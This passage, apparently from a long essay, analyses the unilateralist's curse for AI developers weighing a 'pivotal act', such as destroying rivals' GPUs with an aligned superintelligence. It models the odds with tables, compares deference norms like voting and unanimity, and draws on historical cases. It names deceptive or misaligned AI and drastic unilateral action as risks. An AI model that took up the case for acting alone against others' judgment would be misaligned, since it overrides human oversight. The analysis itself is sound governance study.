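These figures leave out time. Four governments might need ten years to agree and build the system, which is far too long if Yudkowsky is right about how quickly rivals catch up. Critics of the whole idea of a decisive act expect AI to become safe the way engineers make a nuclear power station safe, with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Yudkowsky's supporters answer that many small improvements may never add up to safety, and that history is a poor guide to something so new.

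### Three judgments at once

A developer considering a pivotal act has to judge how safe its own system is, how dangerous its rivals are, and what will happen afterwards.

If the developer is wrong about its own system, the act may cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Critch notes that the AI might be deceptive, or misaligned in some other way that nobody understands. The developer also cannot rehearse the act. Yudkowsky observes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at destroying the world's GPUs, because other people would notice.

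If the developer is wrong about its rivals, it has attacked other people's property, and perhaps other countries, for no good reason.

If the developer is wrong about the aftermath, destroying chips may gain it only a short delay. People would still know how to make them, and those who didn't understand why theirs had been destroyed would want to build more. To prevent this, the developer might have to suppress these people for as long as the danger lasted. That is a much larger undertaking than destroying hardware once, and it is why people fear a permanent dictatorship.

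Suppose the developer has an 80% chance of being right about each of the three questions. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. It would be about 73% with a 90% chance on each, and about 22% with a 60% chance. The judgments may not be independent, since a developer that is too optimistic about its own system may also be too optimistic about what follows. With an 80% chance on each, the chance of being right about all three could range from 40%, if no two errors ever occurred together, to 80%, if the errors always occurred together.

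The 51% figure is for a typical developer. The developer that acts may well have a lower chance, because the curse means it will tend to be too optimistic about its own system and the aftermath, and too pessimistic about its rivals.

### What waiting is worth

A 51% chance of success may be enough to justify acting. Suppose a good future counts as 1 and a catastrophe as 0, and that the act ends well only if all three judgments are right. The act is then worth 0.51, and it is better than waiting if waiting has less than a 51% chance of ending well. This slightly underrates the act, because a needless attack on harmless rivals might not end in catastrophe.

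Yudkowsky thinks waiting has almost no chance of working. He writes that he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. That is a large improvement for someone who otherwise expects everyone to die, though it sounds reckless to someone who expects things to go fairly well without it. This reasoning does not depend on linear value, because someone content with a decent future should also prefer a 51% chance of having one to almost none.

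To see how the curse applies here, suppose the act's true chance of ending well is 51%, and five developers each estimate this chance and the chance that waiting ends well. Their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the scale used earlier for gambles with small chances. Each developer acts if it thinks acting is more likely to end well than waiting.

| True chance that waiting ends well | Better choice | One developer acts | At least one of five acts |
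|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Act | 94% | practically always |
| 40% | Act | 62% | 99% |
| 60% | Wait | 40% | 92% |
| 75% | Wait | 23% | 72% |
| 90% | Wait | 6% | 28% |

In the first two rows, the act is worthwhile and extra developers make it more likely that somebody carries it out. The curse appears only in the last three rows. If waiting has a 75% chance of ending well, a pivotal act lowers the chance of a good future by 24 percentage points, and at least one of five developers attempts it 72% of the time, so the average loss is about 17 points.

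The curse therefore doesn't apply if waiting is bad enough to make the act worthwhile. It also doesn't apply if only one developer is capable of the act, although that developer can still act by mistake, as it would 40% of the time in the third row. Yudkowsky himself estimates that five others would catch up with the first developer in less than two years. The curse can apply even if they become capable at different times, because if the first one holds back, the second gets its chance later.

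Believing that waiting is hopeless doesn't exempt a developer from the curse. That belief is one of the two estimates in the example, and the developer most pessimistic about waiting is among the most likely to act. Critch and Yudkowsky agree about most of the dangers of a pivotal act but disagree about what will happen if nobody attempts one. A developer would need good evidence on that question before it could treat itself as an exception.

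There is some evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter. According to a Lawfare review of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, the case for AI-driven extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclusively answer any of them, and perhaps nobody can. If alignment were easier than they think, the case for waiting would be stronger, but a developer would also be more likely to control its own system.

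The third question includes how the public and governments will react, and events in 2026 give Critch some support by showing that outsiders can change their minds quickly. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly about AI, the weekly review *AI #185* described an "avalanche" of people openly admitting they thought AI might kill everyone. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and that AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another. But talks and public alarm are still far from a working system of control, and Yudkowsky could accept all of this and still think control will come too late.

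### From a lone developer to a treaty

Yudkowsky's own organisation, MIRI, now seeks action by governments. MIRI (2025) says that its main work from 2000 until about 2022 was technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe, and that it has since turned to raising the alarm. By 2024, its stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Yudkowsky told the New York Times in 2025 that he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports.

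In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* rejects the idea that a responsible developer should get ahead of the others. It argues that current methods don't produce AI that does what its operators intend, so it makes no difference how careful or well-meaning the winner of the race is.

This follows from Yudkowsky's earlier premises if one gives up on the first of the three judgments. If no developer can align its system in time, a pivotal act and waiting while others race both have almost no chance of ending well. The remaining option is to make waiting safer by stopping everyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky said that restraint would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. The example agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 aims at both, mainly by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting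 certain kinds of AI research (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI (2026) returned to the subject in May, and in October it updated a memo that, according to MIRI, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international governance.

The new plan keeps some of the old one. The book's online resources say that monitoring can't last forever and that the world will need some other way out. One suggestion, already on Arbital's list of pivotal acts, is to make people smart enough to solve the alignment problem. The new plan also still involves force. MIRI compares its agreement to a defensive military coalition and discusses how to stop countries from running secret projects. But many governments, rather than one company, would have to judge the plan worthwhile.

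It also matters which government acts, and how. A May 2025 paper on AI governance describes four paths the world might take, according to an online *Summary* of the paper. On one, the United States races to build superintelligence and asserts control over AI development everywhere, which resembles a pivotal act by a state. The paper argues that this path risks catastrophe, as does sabotage between rival nations. It argues that the only one of the four that avoids catastrophe is for countries to cooperate in building the means to shut down dangerous AI and to halt development if necessary.

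Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, has also argued against relying on a lone developer. The forecast has two endings, and in the happier one developers pause at the last minute, without an agreement, to solve alignment. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called this a "terrifying path" and said that people shouldn't aim for it. In July 2026 he and his co-authors recommended a deal between all the major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under their plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and be open about everything except their model weights. Outsiders could then check a developer's opinion of its own system, which they couldn't do if the developer carried out a pivotal act in secret.

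Some leaders of AI companies now also ask governments for the extra time that a forcible pivotal act was supposed to secure. A 2026 statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

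The pivotal act still has defenders, at least in a milder form. In 2025 a campaigner for public awareness of AI risk proposed a version without permanent suppression, in which an aligned superintelligence would demonstrate its power without harming anyone, explain to the world how dangerous such systems are, and then switch itself off. People would then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. This is close to Critch's suggestion of persuading outsiders with evidence, and it removes much of the worry about what a developer would do with lasting control.

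But the developer would still have to launch a superintelligence on its own judgment, and trust it to cause no harm and switch itself off. If the developer had an 80% chance of being right about its system, there would be a 20% chance of disaster before the public had decided anything. Critch wants developers to show outsiders earlier, weaker systems, so that a mistake about one of them would be less likely to be fatal. The milder act is therefore worth the extra risk only if those demonstrations would fail to persuade people in time.

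## Norms of deference: whom to ask, and what each rule achieves

A norm of deference requires the developer keenest to take a drastic action, such as a pivotal act, to let some group, person or institution decide whether to attempt it, even when the developer disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues propose several such norms as ways of following a single principle.

### The principle of conformity

Under the principle, anyone in a unilateralist situation who is acting for the common good should reduce their chance of undertaking or spoiling the initiative alone "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means judged before anyone knows how the initiative will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, it can be expected to remove the surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause.

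The principle of conformity is less demanding than its name suggests, because it doesn't require anyone to agree with the majority and allows some lone action, as long as there isn't too much of it. But Bostrom and colleagues define success by what happens when everybody complies, so the principle gives little guidance to a developer whose rivals ignore it.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three routes to compliance. The most obvious is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. The 2013 version of the paper calls fully shared information ideal where people can achieve it. If the five actors from the earlier model average their estimates, they wrongly take a step worth −1 only 1.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when each acts alone. But communication takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the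 step in dispute, as it was for the scientists with the airborne virus. People can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

An actor can instead adjust its own estimate to allow for the curse, for instance by using a higher threshold. The experiments suggest that few people do this well.

The remaining route is moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer can keep believing that deployment is right, and argue for it in public, while leaving the decision to someone else. The actors therefore don't have to settle their disagreement. People with different moral theories can accept this norm for different reasons. A rule consequentialist, who judges actions by the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted, might see it as a real moral rule. Others might treat it as a practical aid to doing what is best.

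### Seven ways for five actors to decide

The table compares decision rules for the same five actors, each of which honestly approves a step if its own estimate is above zero. The last column gives the average gain per opportunity, again assuming that good and bad steps are equally common. The maximum possible average gain, with perfect knowledge, is 0.40.

| What it takes to go ahead | Step worth −1 goes ahead | Step worth +1 is missed | Average gain |
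|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by any one actor | 57.8% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| Approval by any two | 18.1% | 0.3% | 0.32 |
| Approval by one designated actor | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.28 |
| Approval by a majority | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| Approval by at least four | 0.3% | 18.1% | 0.32 |
| Approval by all five | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.21 |
| A positive average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.36 |

Majority voting does nearly as well as pooling all the evidence, although each voter reveals only a yes or a no. Requiring a second approval removes much of the curse when there are five actors, but it helps less as the group grows. With twenty actors, at least two wrongly approve the step 85% of the time. The online essay *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* therefore treats the curse as the extreme case of a wider problem, in which a few mistaken actors can together do what most of the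 group rightly rejects.

Under Bostrom and colleagues' simplest norm, an arbitrary member of the group able to take the step, such as the tallest, takes it if she thinks it worthwhile, and everyone else holds back. Nobody has to exchange opinions, but everyone has to know who is in the group. If two of the five each believed they were the tallest, the bad step would happen 29% of the time instead of 15.9%.

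Letting the tallest member decide removes the group's bias towards action but doesn't correct her own errors. If she overestimates the step's value by one standard deviation, she takes it half the time. Choosing the decider for her judgment would help more. A decider whose errors were half the usual size would wrongly take the step only 2.3% of the time, less often than a majority of five ordinary members. But the group would have to agree on who that is, and each of five AI developers would probably nominate itself as the most careful. Bostrom and colleagues also think people are very unlikely to accept rule by the tallest.

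### Following the law and other institutions

Another proposed norm is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the curse would disappear once everyone did so. People are more likely to accept a decider who already has authority. A custom can be enough to prevent one person from deciding alone. In the early 2000s, some people feared that two published studies could help those developing biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for material that was especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice on whether to publish those papers. The agreement had no legal force, but it meant that a paper no longer appeared just because one editor thought it safe.

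National law can do the same within a country, but it fails when the developers are in different countries. Suppose all five developers work in one country, and its regulator decides for them with the same accuracy as each of them. A step worth −1 then goes ahead 15.9% of the time. If each developer works in a different country and obeys its own regulator, the step goes ahead if any of the five regulators allows it. The country with the most favourable estimate then decides for the world, and the figure rises back to 57.8%. More accurate regulators would reduce the problem without removing it. If their errors were half as large, a single regulator would wrongly allow the step 2.3% of the time, but at least one of five would do so 10.9% of the time.

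An institution may also be unsuited to a particular risk. Armstrong gives the example of leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s, when governments had little ability to detect or control pollution. He argues that the designer should have taken much more care because nobody else would catch a mistake. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them did have institutions to consult. When critics challenged them, they tended to rely on internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those procedures were built for ordinary research, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they could cope with a small chance of an enormous disaster.

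He also expects large technology companies to need more caution than small ones. A large company can release a product to many people at once, and governments may be unable to regulate a popular product away afterwards. A developer can't then justify a bold deployment by saying that the law will correct any mistake.

When no suitable institution exists, the actors can agree to wait while they create one. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They gave up some months of research, and each of them could expect to return to it. A developer that thinks it has only a few months' lead over its rivals would find a similar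 pause much harder to accept.

### Voting, and guessing how a vote would go

Under Bostrom and colleagues' next norm, actors should promote a majority vote among everyone able to take the step, obey the result, and encourage others to do the same. One wildly optimistic voter can't decide the outcome, and biases partly cancel if the voters don't all share them. People are also used to settling disputes by voting.

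Deciding in a group may restrain people even before they vote. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) reports an experiment on interfering with other people's choices, in which groups discussed their decisions in an online chat. The first proposal in these chats contained significantly fewer interventions than people made when they decided alone, and people who personally favoured intervening often avoided proposing it. This reluctance could help restrain a reckless developer, but if people hide their real opinions, a vote loses some of the information that makes it accurate.

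A vote needs a known group whose members can communicate and will obey the result. If one of the five developers votes but then follows its own judgment, the chance that someone takes the step worth −1 rises from 3.1% to 17%. With two such developers, it is 29%. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar case where five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project, and one of them wants a vote but will ignore the result. They suggest that the other four might reasonably exclude it, because it would influence their decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it may be fairer and may encourage others to comply, but it doesn't stop that nation from acting.

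The developers might therefore sign an agreement to be bound by the vote. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how parties form binding agreements, points out that such an agreement needs everybody's signature to begin but that usually any one party can leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change allows withdrawal, as do most treaties and commercial contracts. Among the five developers, the most likely to leave is the one that most wants to take the step. Any developer could therefore block the agreement by refusing to sign, or sign and later withdraw to take the forbidden step. Only outside enforcement, such as a supranational court or a financial penalty for leaving, would keep an unwilling party in.

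For actors who can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues propose an imaginary vote. Each should act if and only if it judges that most of those able to act would approve. If everyone predicts the others' views accurately, this works as well as a real vote. They expect it to help somewhat even when the predictions are poor, as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

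That condition is hard to meet. In the model behind the table's last column, an actor that knows only its own estimate cannot tell whether it is an optimist. A positive estimate is evidence that the step is good, and therefore that the others' estimates are positive too. So every actor that favours the step should predict that a majority would favour it, and the bad step still goes ahead 57.8% of the time. The imaginary vote helps only actors that have some other evidence of the others' opinions.

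Fairly good predictions may not be enough either, because the curse applies to the predictions too. If just one of the five wrongly predicts a yes vote, the step goes ahead. Suppose each has an independent 90% chance of predicting the vote correctly. At least one is wrong 41% of the time, and a step worth −1 goes ahead about 43% of the time. Even with 99% accuracy, it goes ahead about 8% of the time, more than twice as often as under a real vote.

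*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) raises a further objection to AI systems that try to work out what is best for people without involving them. People can't foresee every new situation that a powerful technology will create, so nobody can fully predict what they would want in those situations. Even a correct prediction would lack legitimacy, because the people affected took no part in the decision. The same objection applies to a developer that imagines what the public would want instead of asking.

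### Requiring everyone to agree

Requiring everyone's consent is by far the safest rule in the table when a step is bad, so it may seem the natural choice if a mistake could be catastrophic. But it blocks so many good steps that its average gain is as low as when anyone can act alone. It doesn't satisfy the principle of conformity, because it leads to too few initiatives instead of too many.

How many of five actors should have to approve a step depends on how much worse a mistaken go-ahead is than a missed opportunity. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common and each actor recognises either kind 84.1% of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the step is good by 5.3, and each refusal divides them by 5.3. The odds are 5.3 to one in favour when three approve and two refuse, and 149 to one when four approve and one refuses. A majority is enough if a mistaken go-ahead is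 less than about 5 times as bad as a missed opportunity. Requiring four approvals is better if it is between 5 and 149 times as bad, and unanimity is best only if it is more than 149 times as bad.

Someone who values a decent future highly, and thinks a good step could still happen later, may well put the ratio above 149 when the mistake would be human extinction. Someone with linear value who fears that the chance of the best future will soon disappear may put it far lower. So the developers could disagree about which rule to adopt for the same reasons they disagree about the step.

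Unanimity also changes how much risk a group accepts. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* illustrates this with two people considering a bet that either wins or loses 10 units. Alone, one would accept the bet with at least a 25% chance of winning, and the other with at least a 58% chance. Together they behave like a single person who needs a 73% chance if both must approve, or only 11% if either can approve. The pair is more extreme than either member under both rules because each member sometimes makes mistakes. When both dislike an outcome, they are very unlikely both to approve it by accident, so under unanimity the pair rejects it more reliably than either would alone. Adding members makes the group more extreme under either rule.

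The model also covers groups whose members want opposite things, such as a university department where one faction wants to hire theoreticians and the other empiricists. If the decision must be unanimous, only a candidate near the middle has much chance, and in the example even the most acceptable one is hired only about 20% of the time. Developers with opposed visions of the future would have similar trouble agreeing on any drastic step, including a useful one.

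Unanimity can, however, make people more honest. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* acknowledges earlier findings that unanimity combines information poorly, but it examines committees whose members each gain or lose personally from how they vote. For instance, an AI company's delegate might face blame from the company for voting to delay a product. Under majority rule, one vote often doesn't change the result, so the delegate may vote to avoid blame and leave it to others to get the decision right. Unanimity reduces this free-riding and can lead members to share what they know truthfully.

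Dishonesty would be a serious problem among real developers under any of these rules. A company that wants to be first has a reason to say that its rivals' systems are too dangerous to deploy. Its refusal may therefore reflect only its commercial interests, whereas a refusal from one of five honest voters is evidence against the step.

### Who should be asked

The voting norms give a vote to each actor able to undertake the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues defend this mainly on practical grounds, because that group is often easy to identify, but they leave open whether it is the right one. They imagine an initiative that three actors could undertake. Two of the three favour it, so a vote among them would approve it, even though almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. The electorate could instead include everyone competent to judge the initiative, or everyone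 it would affect.

For AI developers, a vote among those able to act would probably also be less accurate, because those who thought the technology too dangerous didn't build it. Suppose five developers each built a powerful system because they estimated the value of doing so at above zero, when the true value was −1. Before deploying, each makes a new estimate, whose error has a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the first. Each now wrongly approves deployment 39% of the time, compared with 15.9% without this selection. A majority of the five wrongly approves it 31% of the time, ten times as often as a majority of five unselected people.

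Outsiders know less about the technology than the developers do, but they could still do better. If five outsiders made independent errors twice as large as the developers', a majority of them would wrongly approve the step 17% of the time, and adding more outsiders would lower that rate. This advantage depends on their errors being independent, so a public that got all its opinions about AI from the same few commentators would lose it.

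A comment on the online post *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* makes this point with an imaginary guru. If 90% of a population take their opinion from one guru, the majority view is one person's opinion. The 10% who disagree may follow many different teachers and have reached their shared view separately, which makes their agreement more impressive. The comment also says that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock looks for forecasters who don't usually agree and pays special attention when they do.

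So a developer should choose advisers partly because their mistakes are likely to differ from its own. Suppose it averages its estimate with those of four equally skilled advisers from the same professional culture, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with its own and with each other's. Its chance of wrongly approving a step worth −1 falls from 15.9% to 11.3%. Consulting an unlimited number of such advisers would lower it only to 9.8%, while consulting a single equally skilled adviser whose errors are independent of the developer's would lower it to 7.9%.

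### Taking risks on other people's behalf

The people affected by a drastic step may also object to the amount of risk, even if they accept the developer's estimates. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes someone who would rather have 30 units of some good for certain than a 50% chance of 100. Her view need not be concave, since she may value every unit equally and still give more weight to the worse outcome. Pettigrew considers this reasonable and thinks utilitarians have no grounds for forbidding it, because utilitarianism is a theory of which outcomes are best, not of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

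If many attitudes to risk are reasonable, a person choosing for others needs to know whose attitude to use. The philosopher Lara Buchak answers that we should use the attitude of the person affected if we know it, and otherwise assume they are cautious. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, she argues on grounds like these that climate policy should put more weight on the worse possible consequences while still giving some weight to the better ones.

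Pettigrew adapts this to groups whose members differ in how cautious they are. In his example, a climber leads a roped party of eight to the foot of a dangerous stretch, where a fall would badly injure them all. She has no time to consult the others but knows them well. The members of the party agree about how likely a fall is and how much the summit is worth, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the more cautious members deserve extra weight when a choice could seriously harm them. He doesn't give them a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if the most cautious citizens object.

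Adopting the public's caution could change the decision of a developer with linear value. In the earlier example, such a developer valued a decent future at 0.01 and gambled on a 2% chance of the best one. In Buchak's theory, a cautious person gives the chance of the better outcome less weight than its probability. One simple version raises the probability to the power of 1.5, so a 50% chance counts as about 35% and a 2% chance as only about 0.3%. That makes the gamble worse than the decent future, so the developer would decline it, even though it still valued the future linearly. It would accept the gamble only if the chance of success were above 4.6%.

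Deferring to other people's attitude to risk changes only how the developer weighs the outcomes it has estimated. It wouldn't correct the estimates themselves, so a developer that wrongly believed the chance was 6% would still gamble, however cautious the attitude it had adopted. A vote allows other people's estimates and values to influence the decision.

Caution can also favour drastic action. Pettigrew imagines a 1 in 100,000 chance of a very long and happy future, and a 1 in 10 million chance of an equally long and miserable one. Ordinary expected value gives the happy future a hundred times as much weight. A cautious weighting, with the power of 1.5, gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one. A cautious utilitarian might conclude that it would be better to hasten a painless human extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as proof that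 one of the starting assumptions is wrong, and doesn't say whether he accepts it. A cautious public could likewise favour a drastic step by a developer if it were more afraid of what might happen without one.

A utilitarian can reply that other people's attitudes to risk have no authority of their own. On this view, if an act has the highest expected welfare, a bystander's caution is no more a reason to avoid it than his moral opinions would be, although any distress the act causes him does count. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, also dispute that we need to consider others' attitudes to risk at all. Pettigrew holds that utilitarianism doesn't provide an attitude to risk, so the utilitarian has to get one from somewhere else. If several are reasonable, the developer should use one that it can justify to the people affected.

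Andreas Mogensen objects that this justification can fail in the cases where people most want it. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew's reply to him, discusses an example with two people, Asa and Bea. A safe option gives each of them 2 units of welfare. A gamble gives 5 units to one and nothing to the other, with even odds for each. Both are cautious and prefer the safe option. But the gamble is certain to produce 5 units in total and the safe option only 4, so somebody who cares about total welfare will choose the gamble whatever attitude to risk they adopt. Pettigrew accepts this result. He says that we must mainly justify to Asa and Bea the attitude to risk and the probabilities we used, rather than the choice itself.

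That answer would satisfy few people who had just lost a gamble they had all opposed. It also shows that Pettigrew's principle gives people much less say than a vote does. Asa and Bea would both have voted for the safe option, but a developer that adopted only their aversion to risk would override them.

Future generations are harder to include. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known way of combining people's risk attitudes both respects those attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice that shapes the distant future also determines who is born, so someone who owes her existence to a risky choice may have no complaint that it ignored her caution. Neither problem arises for the billions of people alive today who would share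 the risk of a drastic step, and whoever takes that step could ask them what risks they would accept.

### Before taking a drastic step

Organisations that campaign for digital minds (AI systems that might deserve moral consideration for their own sake) face a similar problem. One group might make the subject a national political issue too early and spoil the prospects of all the others. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests practical steps for such groups to take before acting, and most of these steps would also suit an AI developer.

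In the essay's example, ten groups each judge a difficult proposal correctly 90% of the time. When the proposal is harmful, all ten hold back only 35% of the time. If searching for flaws in their own reasoning cut each group's error rate to 7%, all ten would hold back 48% of the time. If criticism from outsiders then cut the error rate to 3%, they would all hold back 74% of the time. If only one group took both steps, the figure would be just 38%. A careful developer therefore has good reason to persuade its rivals to invite criticism too.

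A developer can begin by asking whether others have thought of the same step and, if so, why none of them took it, since they may have found a flaw. This question is especially useful to the organisation that came up with the idea, because people tend to overrate their own ideas and may have had this one only because they overlooked something. The developer should collect other people's estimates before sharing its own, because hearing its estimate first may lead them to repeat its errors.

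It should also choose the decision rule before it knows the answers, because a developer that sees them first can always find a reason to prefer whichever rule lets it go ahead. For a step that could be catastrophic, the calculations above support requiring more than a bare majority and including voters who didn't choose to build the technology.

If the developer loses the vote, it may still be able to bargain. In the essay's example, one group wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would damage its own. Both would prefer a patient, technical approach to having both campaigns at once, so they can agree to take that approach instead. Similarly, two developers with rival plans for a pivotal act might both prefer a shared pause to a race to act first.

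Sometimes a developer can't consult anyone, for example because describing the step would reveal how to carry it out. It then has to rely on a higher threshold for acting, and on asking what it would mean if everyone else had held back. The essay applies this question to timing as well. An organisation that plans to act long before any of its peers would is probably acting too early, so it should move its date closer to theirs. Error-prone organisations are also more likely both to act alone by mistake and to carry out the step badly. If a developer finds that it is the only one ready to act, this is some evidence that it is one of the less reliable ones, which gives it another reason to wait.

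## When deference does harm

A developer that always waits for others to agree will avoid many mistakes, but it will also hold back when it is right and the others are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle of conformity might have done harm if people had followed it in the past.

### People who defied their peers and were right

Bostrom and colleagues "backtest" the principle by asking how history would have gone if everyone had obeyed it. They concede that the world might be no better off, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. In the 2013 version, they give the example of Galileo, who it seems should, under the principle, have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this embarrassing for their argument.

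The record of lone defiance may look better than it really was, because people will remember the successes if they were rarer than the failures but more spectacular. Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations for why lone action might really have done more good than harm, and each has different implications for people deciding whether to act alone today.

Deference can do harm when other pressures already hold people back. Scholars of past ages may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case the curse brought the amount of lone action closer to the right level. In the model of five actors, suppose fear of punishment already stops each of them from acting on any estimate below 1.13, the best threshold. If they then learn about the curse and each add the same amount of caution again, they will act only on estimates above 2.26. The group will then miss 58% of steps worth +1, up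 from 5%, and its average gain will fall from 0.33 to 0.21, about what it would be if nobody were cautious.

The other explanation is luck. People are much more likely to keep winning bad bets for centuries if the bets are correlated. A gambler who makes a hundred even-money bets, each with a 40% chance of winning, comes out ahead less than 2% of the time if the bets are independent, but 40% of the time if they all depend on the same event. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that history's dissidents were in effect sharing one large bet on the benefits of science and innovation, and that they won it.

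If the good record was luck, people today should adopt the principle, since winning a bad bet is no reason to repeat it. If the curse was offsetting too much conformity, whether they should adopt it depends on whether that conformity persists. Removing only one of two opposite biases could make things worse, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. They suspect that the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because honours and prizes now go to people who are original or first.

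AI developers seem to be in a similar position, since investors and the press reward whoever is first. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues also suggest that people's natural reluctance to act alone is usually too weak to cancel the curse, although their participants faced no punishment for dissent. Employees may be more reluctant, because an engineer who opposes her employer's plan risks her job and her friendships. A developer's staff could therefore be too slow to oppose it even when the developer is too ready to defy the rest of the world.

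### The case that the curse is mostly good

David Hornbein goes further in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, the 2020 post whose comments supplied the example of the guru. He argues that the pressures against lone action are permanent. People go along with groups that are obviously wrong, stay loyal to their friends, and punish dissenters with anything from lost funding to execution. Finding a better way of doing things is already hard, and a general principle of conformity would make it harder. In the few areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, Hornbein thinks that people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to specific harms instead of a vague rule.

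Hornbein's examples of beneficial lone action include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. They don't count against the model, because it assumes that everyone involved wants what is best for all. The Nazis and the slaveholders didn't, so their opposition was no evidence that Schindler or Tubman had made a mistake. One reply to Hornbein makes the same point about Galileo and the Church. Hornbein also cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov's judgment helped prevent a drastic step, so the case supports caution at least as much as boldness.

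Ignaz Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein. He urged other doctors to wash their hands, and many rejected his advice, though they presumably also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing, count the deaths and stop if it did no good, so following his advice would have done little harm if he had been wrong.

Hornbein's claim about dangerous technology is weaker. Joseph Rotblat was an altruist acting alone, and his decision to speak apparently started Britain's bomb project. Asking for specific harms is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the curse is most troublesome when people have discussed those harms and still disagree about how likely they are.

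A commenter replied that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology has entered a new phase. Somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun if its inventor had not, so his decision mainly affected when it appeared, whereas some future inventions could end human history. Another commenter objected that people in every age could have said the same, and that gunpowder, iron and new trade routes all alarmed people without leading to disaster for humanity. But the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that the risk is negligible. If a thousand bold inventions had each carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving them all, and in the other 63% of cases nobody would be left to observe the outcome.

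One reply proposes a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Like moral deference, it leaves people free to disagree, which protects the independent judgments that make a vote accurate. Under it, Galileo could have kept arguing, because he was trying to change people's minds rather than impose a result on them. The compromise is harder to apply when speaking is itself the drastic step.

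### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave the press a secret government history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. The Defense Department had made only fifteen copies, according to Kobrick's *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (2019). Bostrom and colleagues presume that most people with access to the papers thought a leak would do harm. If so, deferring to an imagined majority vote among them would have kept Ellsberg from leaking the papers.

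That would have been a poor vote to follow. As a reply to Hornbein observes, many of those people had taken part in the policies that the papers exposed. Their silence may therefore have reflected their own interests. Few of them were fully informed either. UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?* describes Ellsberg as one of very few people to have read all 7,000 pages.

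Ellsberg did consult others before he went to the press. *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from his memoir, describes his attempts to find a senator who would release the study. William Fulbright had nearly all of it by December 1970, but asked, "Isn't it after all only history?" His aide worried that the Senate would lose access to classified documents if Fulbright released them. Ellsberg sounded out Gaylord Nelson, found him unwilling to try anything unconventional, and left without offering him the papers. George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed enthusiastically to read them out in the Senate, then called a week later to say he couldn't.

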